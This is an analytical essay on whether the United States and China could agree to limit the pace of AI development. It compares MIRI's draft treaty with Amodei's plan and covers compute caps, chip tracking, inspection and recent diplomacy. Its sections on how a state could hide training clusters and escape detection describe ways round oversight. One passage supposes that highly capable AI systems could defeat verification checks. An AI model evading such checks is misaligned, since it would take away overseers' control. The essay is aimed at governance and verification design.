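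Cloning raises the same doubt. Henry Greely (2020) observes in *Human reproductive cloning* that scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013, and that many countries never banned using them to make babies. Yet as far as Greely knows, nobody has tried, even where it is legal. If bans were the main obstacle, someone would probably have gone to a country without one. The religious group that claimed to have cloned a baby did move to the Bahamas after American regulators stopped its work in West Virginia.

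Greely calls the absence of attempts to clone a human "a real mystery" and suggests that newer techniques may have drawn attention away. Scientists can now make a patient's own stem cells without cloning an embryo, and editing genes with CRISPR was a more exciting prospect than copying a person. If hardly anyone wants a clone, the lack of clones is poor evidence that people can resist a technology they do want, such as frontier AI.

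### Possible or likely

The limits on heritable gene editing show that rivals sometimes hold back to avoid a serious harm. They don't show whether rivals would make large sacrifices to do so, because rivals who hold back only when they give up little would have accepted the same limits.

The nuclear agreements are better evidence for the first view, because both superpowers gave up weapons that their generals wanted. Given that precedent, an AI agreement between rivals looks realistic if each side can check on the other and neither has to accept permanent inferiority. Neither condition holds yet between the United States and China. On this record, mutual restraint in AI is possible but not likely under present conditions.

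The timing of the genetic limits may be the most useful thing to copy. Regulators set the first ones long before anyone could make money from germline changes. It is too late for that with AI in general, but it may not be too late with AI systems that build their successors without human help, since no company yet depends on them for income. But companies are automating their research quickly, and a limit will be much harder to agree on once they rely on these systems.

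## What a US–China agreement on pace would need

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but had accepted no limit on how fast either develops AI. An agreement on pace would have to specify what the two countries restrict, how they measure it, who inspects, what happens after a breach and how the agreement ends. These choices depend on one another, since a restriction is of little use if inspectors can't check it.

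### What the two countries could limit

Public releases are the easiest thing to limit because everyone can see when a company launches a model, but developers could still use unreleased models for their own research.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, without understanding the model. However, compute is an imperfect guide to capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year.

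A cap on training compute would therefore slow progress without stopping it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold gain from algorithms, that is equivalent to about 13.5 times as much compute each year. If the two countries froze training compute but did not restrict algorithms, the yearly gain would fall to threefold. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, that is 42% of the former pace.

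The cap would slow progress much less if AI systems sped up the research. If they doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, the yearly gain from algorithms would be ninefold, and progress under the same cap would run at 84% of the former pace. An agreement on pace therefore has to cover automated research too.

An agreement could forbid AI systems to design their successors without human approval, but a busy manager could approve designs without reviewing them. Compliance would be easier to measure under Kokotajlo's idea of limiting research to 20% of a company's computing power. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers. Both can consist of running a finished model, so inspectors would need records of who the computing was done for.

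### What inspectors can see

Chips are the best thing to count. According to the draft treaty, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory those chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new AI chips. They would also have to visit China's chipmakers, which are less important but growing.

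Existing chips are harder to find. Like the draft, the table measures computing power in H100s. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts. The times assume that chips work at half their maximum speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the draft's limit and closer to the scale of frontier models.

| Chips in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Can others find it? |
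| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | 32 years | With great difficulty |

Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat of a very large data centre. A government could try to hide one in a building that already uses a lot of electricity, so the draft suggests inspecting aluminium smelters. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, since 1,000 chips need no more power than a large office building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips because searches are unlikely to find every rogue data centre.

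Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must also check what they are used for. Training normally requires chips to exchange far more data than running models for customers does, so slow cables between chips can prevent large training runs while leaving existing services working. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the work is running the model to generate attempts, which looks like ordinary use. Inspectors could also ask for a record of each job and rerun a sample to check it. Chips that securely report their own activity would be less intrusive, but the draft cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop.

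Better algorithms are much harder to detect, since a few researchers can invent them on ordinary computers. The draft relies mainly on people to reveal secret research. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But a secret project could now use AI agents for much of the work, which would leave fewer people who might talk.

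It may also be very hard to build checks that highly capable AI systems cannot defeat, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The best time to start inspections is therefore before anyone has such systems.

### The draft treaty

People have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, published in November 2025, is much more detailed and would impose a halt, possibly for decades.

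The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, apart from approved exceptions such as medical AI and self-driving cars.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must disclose their code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would forbid new general-purpose models on the scale of one that is two years old. It would let people keep using existing models, because downloaded open weights can't be recalled, but would cap their further training at 10²³ FLOP.

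Owners would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them to run existing models. Sixteen H100s take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so hobbyists could carry on and a small hidden cluster would be of little use for banned training.

If algorithms kept improving, the same amount of computing power would train more capable AI each year. If their efficiency tripled annually, the smallest training runs that need permission would match today's banned runs after a little over four years. The draft therefore also prohibits research into better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

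The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council that would decide by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections. Any member could request a surprise inspection in another country, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year per country. But the council would have to approve each one, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules.

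Members could still act on their own evidence. Under the draft, they would start with sanctions and, as a last resort, could use sabotage, seize chips or launch air strikes, which the other members promise not to treat as aggression. This might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept the bombing of its data centres because a treaty allowed it. If one of them cheated, the realistic penalty would be that the other also resumed training, which can be enough to deter cheating if each would detect it quickly.

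Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, admit that neither government wants such a treaty yet and suggest reaching it in six stages:

1. The two leaders declare some uses of AI off limits, and promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Officials set up secure channels, disclose their most important AI systems confidentially each year and announce large training runs in advance.
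3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments on problems such as unemployment.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those solutions in place.

Scher and colleagues also concede that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, cost industry and investors money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

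The lost benefits could be very large. The break-even rule used earlier counts only people now alive and assumes that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths. Under that rule, a 20-year halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 7.3 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues often use, a halt of more than about 27 years would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. Existing models and the permitted medical research would reduce the losses.

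The concession about the American lead may go too far, because each country would keep the models it already had, and the best American ones are better. China would give up most of its chance to catch up in return for the United States not extending its lead. Beijing might object to that as strongly as it did to Amodei's terms.

The draft's focus on training is also out of date. Scher and colleagues chose it because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being used. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. A treaty signed now would also have to control how developers use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive checks.

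### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to have enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. The plan has three steps. The parties need not take them strictly in order, and some may be much harder than others.

The first is embedded evaluators, staff from an organisation such as METR who would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would also help judge the training process, in addition to the finished model. This could reveal things that counting chips would miss, such as AI agents doing most of the research for the next model. Anthropic has already committed to this step.

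Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The precedent is mixed, because the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Similarly, someone needs the power to stop a training run when evaluators report a problem.

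The second step is a common limit on pace among companies in democratic countries. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

| | Draft treaty | Amodei's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Halt development until it is safe | Slow development enough for safety work to keep up |
| What it limits | Training compute and research | The rate of unchecked progress |
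| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | Outside evaluators inside the companies |
| What they can see best | Chips, power and large training runs | Training methods, incidents and how models behave |
| Who goes first | The United States and China together | Anthropic, then other companies in democracies |

Amodei's plan can begin without China, which is a great practical advantage. But embedded evaluators alone do not solve the problem of trust between countries. Beijing would be very unlikely to let an American organisation place evaluators inside DeepSeek, and Washington would not trust a report from evaluators Beijing had chosen. The draft treaty would address this by placing auditors from both countries in the riskiest organisations, though each country would then suspect the other's auditors of spying.

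The two designs could complement each other. A cap on training compute, checked by counting chips, would limit the largest runs, and evaluators inside the companies would watch for automated research. The two governments could prepare for both before agreeing to any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

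### Could one side cheat in secret?

Someone could probably hide a large training run, at least for a while. The draft estimates that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government hid 10,000 of those chips, 1% to 10% of the total, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days.

Suppose inspectors, spies and whistleblowers together have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month. A cheat with 10,000 chips would have a 67% chance of finishing the run unnoticed. A cheat with 1,000 chips would need more than three years, and its chance of finishing unnoticed would fall to about 2%. Finding the last few large clusters therefore matters much more than finding every small one, and the large clusters are also the easiest to find.

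China has at least as much reason as the United States to worry that the other side would run a secret project. American companies have a far larger number of advanced chips, so the United States would need to hide a smaller share of them to run one. It also has better models, which a secret project could use for research straight away.

An agreement has to make cheating slow enough, and detection likely enough, that neither side expects to gain by cheating, but it does not have to catch every violation. The draft leaves the chips in place, so a country that openly broke the rules could move quickly, but its rival could resume just as quickly. Destroying the chips would give everyone years of warning, but it would also end most of the AI services people use today, and few governments would agree to that.

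### Would inspectors steal secrets?

American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and would not want Chinese inspectors reading their code. The draft lets inspectors read code and data at the training site but not take away any data or storage devices, though they could still remember what they had read.

Inspectors would learn relatively little under a halt, because developers could use only approved methods and nobody would be training a frontier model. Under a pacing agreement, frontier training would continue, so inspectors would have much more to steal. Such an agreement should therefore rely as far as possible on quantities that can be measured from outside, such as the number of chips, the power they use and the data that passes between them. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories and weighed, and sometimes X-rayed,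 the vehicles coming out.

Military data centres are the most difficult case. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites, which makes the treaty easier to sign but also makes those sites the obvious place for a government to put a secret project.

### Who would control the controllers?

An organisation that decides who may train AI, tracks chips and interviews researchers has a lot of power. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence with little public oversight. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a company to build a superintelligence its leaders can control, but it will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is far away and sees only the new surveillance.

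Other countries may also dislike being governed by Washington and Beijing. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei's June essay, argues that if the risks are as great as he describes, a coalition of democracies cannot be enough. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with broad legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson likewise wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

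The third step of Amodei's September plan partly answers the objection. A UN process would also take a long time, whereas the US and Chinese governments have authority over almost all of today's frontier developers. They could start with a bilateral limit and let other countries join and help run it later. Limiting only very large training runs would need far less surveillance than banning a field of research.

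### How would it end?

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once there is, for example, a record of years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence. But the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules, so whichever gained more from the halt could keep it in place indefinitely. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to send its AI chips abroad or disable them. This deters countries from leaving in order to race, but it also makes leaving hard for a country that has decided the treaty was a mistake.

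Negotiators could have the limits lapse unless both countries renew them, say every two years. Both countries would then have to review the evidence regularly. But each side would be tempted to prepare for a race as the deadline approached, and might start early because it expected the other to.

A cap that rises on a fixed schedule avoids both problems. If it doubled every year, progress would continue at about 69% of its former pace, under the earlier assumptions about algorithms. The agreement would loosen automatically, and there would be no single day on which everyone could start using all the chips they had saved up. The two countries could still freeze the cap if tests showed the models were becoming too dangerous. A rising cap suits an agreement to slow progress, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks any further progress could kill everyone.

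### Could the leaders simply talk?

Grace thinks people give up on coordination too easily. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have all said that AI could be catastrophic, and each has a large influence on how fast it develops. Grace asks what would stop them from pausing together if they talked and decided to, since they are rich, clever and good at getting difficult things done. They would also need China's leader, Xi, to agree, but Grace asks why nobody could approach him with an offer.

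The most obvious obstacle is that most AI company leaders depend on others for their power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis answer to boards, investors or a parent company, which could replace them if they stopped making progress. Musk has more control but still needs other people's money. Companies also tend to choose leaders who are extremely committed to building things, and some of those leaders may not believe their own warnings.

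American and Chinese leaders may also prefer racing to an agreement. Suppose two leaders can either share the future equally or race, with each having a 49% chance of getting all of it and a 2% chance that the race destroys it. A leader who values half the future at less than 49% of the whole will race. A leader who thinks they are more likely to win than their rival will be even more willing to race.

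In September 2026, the heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call for pacing, which partly supports Grace's argument. But by early December the companies still had no common limit.

Grace's question is still useful because answering it requires people to name the obstacle. Governments could deal with investors and antitrust law by imposing the same limit on every company, and with mistrust by sending inspectors. The remaining obstacle is whether the two governments are willing to agree, though their leaders did talk twice that autumn.

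### What the governments have agreed

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials during trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out chip export controls, where Washington has the most to offer. The two sides held their first AI dialogue during the same round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

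Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

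Neither Trump nor Xi accepted a limit on pace. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should remain under human control.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Joint standards for testing models could one day support a limit. A week after the speech, the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*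 (2026). It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Neither government appears to have published any result from the November round.

Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quoted him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

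But the agreement restricts only one use of AI, and either army could build a much more capable system without breaking it. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, since satellite images cannot show whether a person approved a strike.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, involves American companies but not China. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could become something like Amodei's embedded evaluators if they get enough access.

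*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Measure | What it does | Does it limit capability? |
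| --- | --- | --- |
| September summit | Sets up a dialogue and an incident channel | No |
| November dialogue | Was due to discuss testing and human oversight | No limit announced |
| Shenzhen statement | Keeps humans involved in military decisions | No, it limits one use |
| White House Accord | Commits six companies to safety teams and audits | No |
| Manchester Compact | Would set common principles | Not as proposed |

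The Shenzhen statement resembles part of stage one of the draft treaty, and the incident channel resembles part of stage two. Neither country has promised to announce large training runs or disclose its data centres. Doing so would be a more useful next step towards a limit than another declaration.

The Manchester Compact could limit the pace of AI development if its members defined human oversight strictly enough. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A rule against any AI system training its successor until named people have reviewed and approved the plan would restrict this. The US and Chinese governments already say that humans should stay in control.
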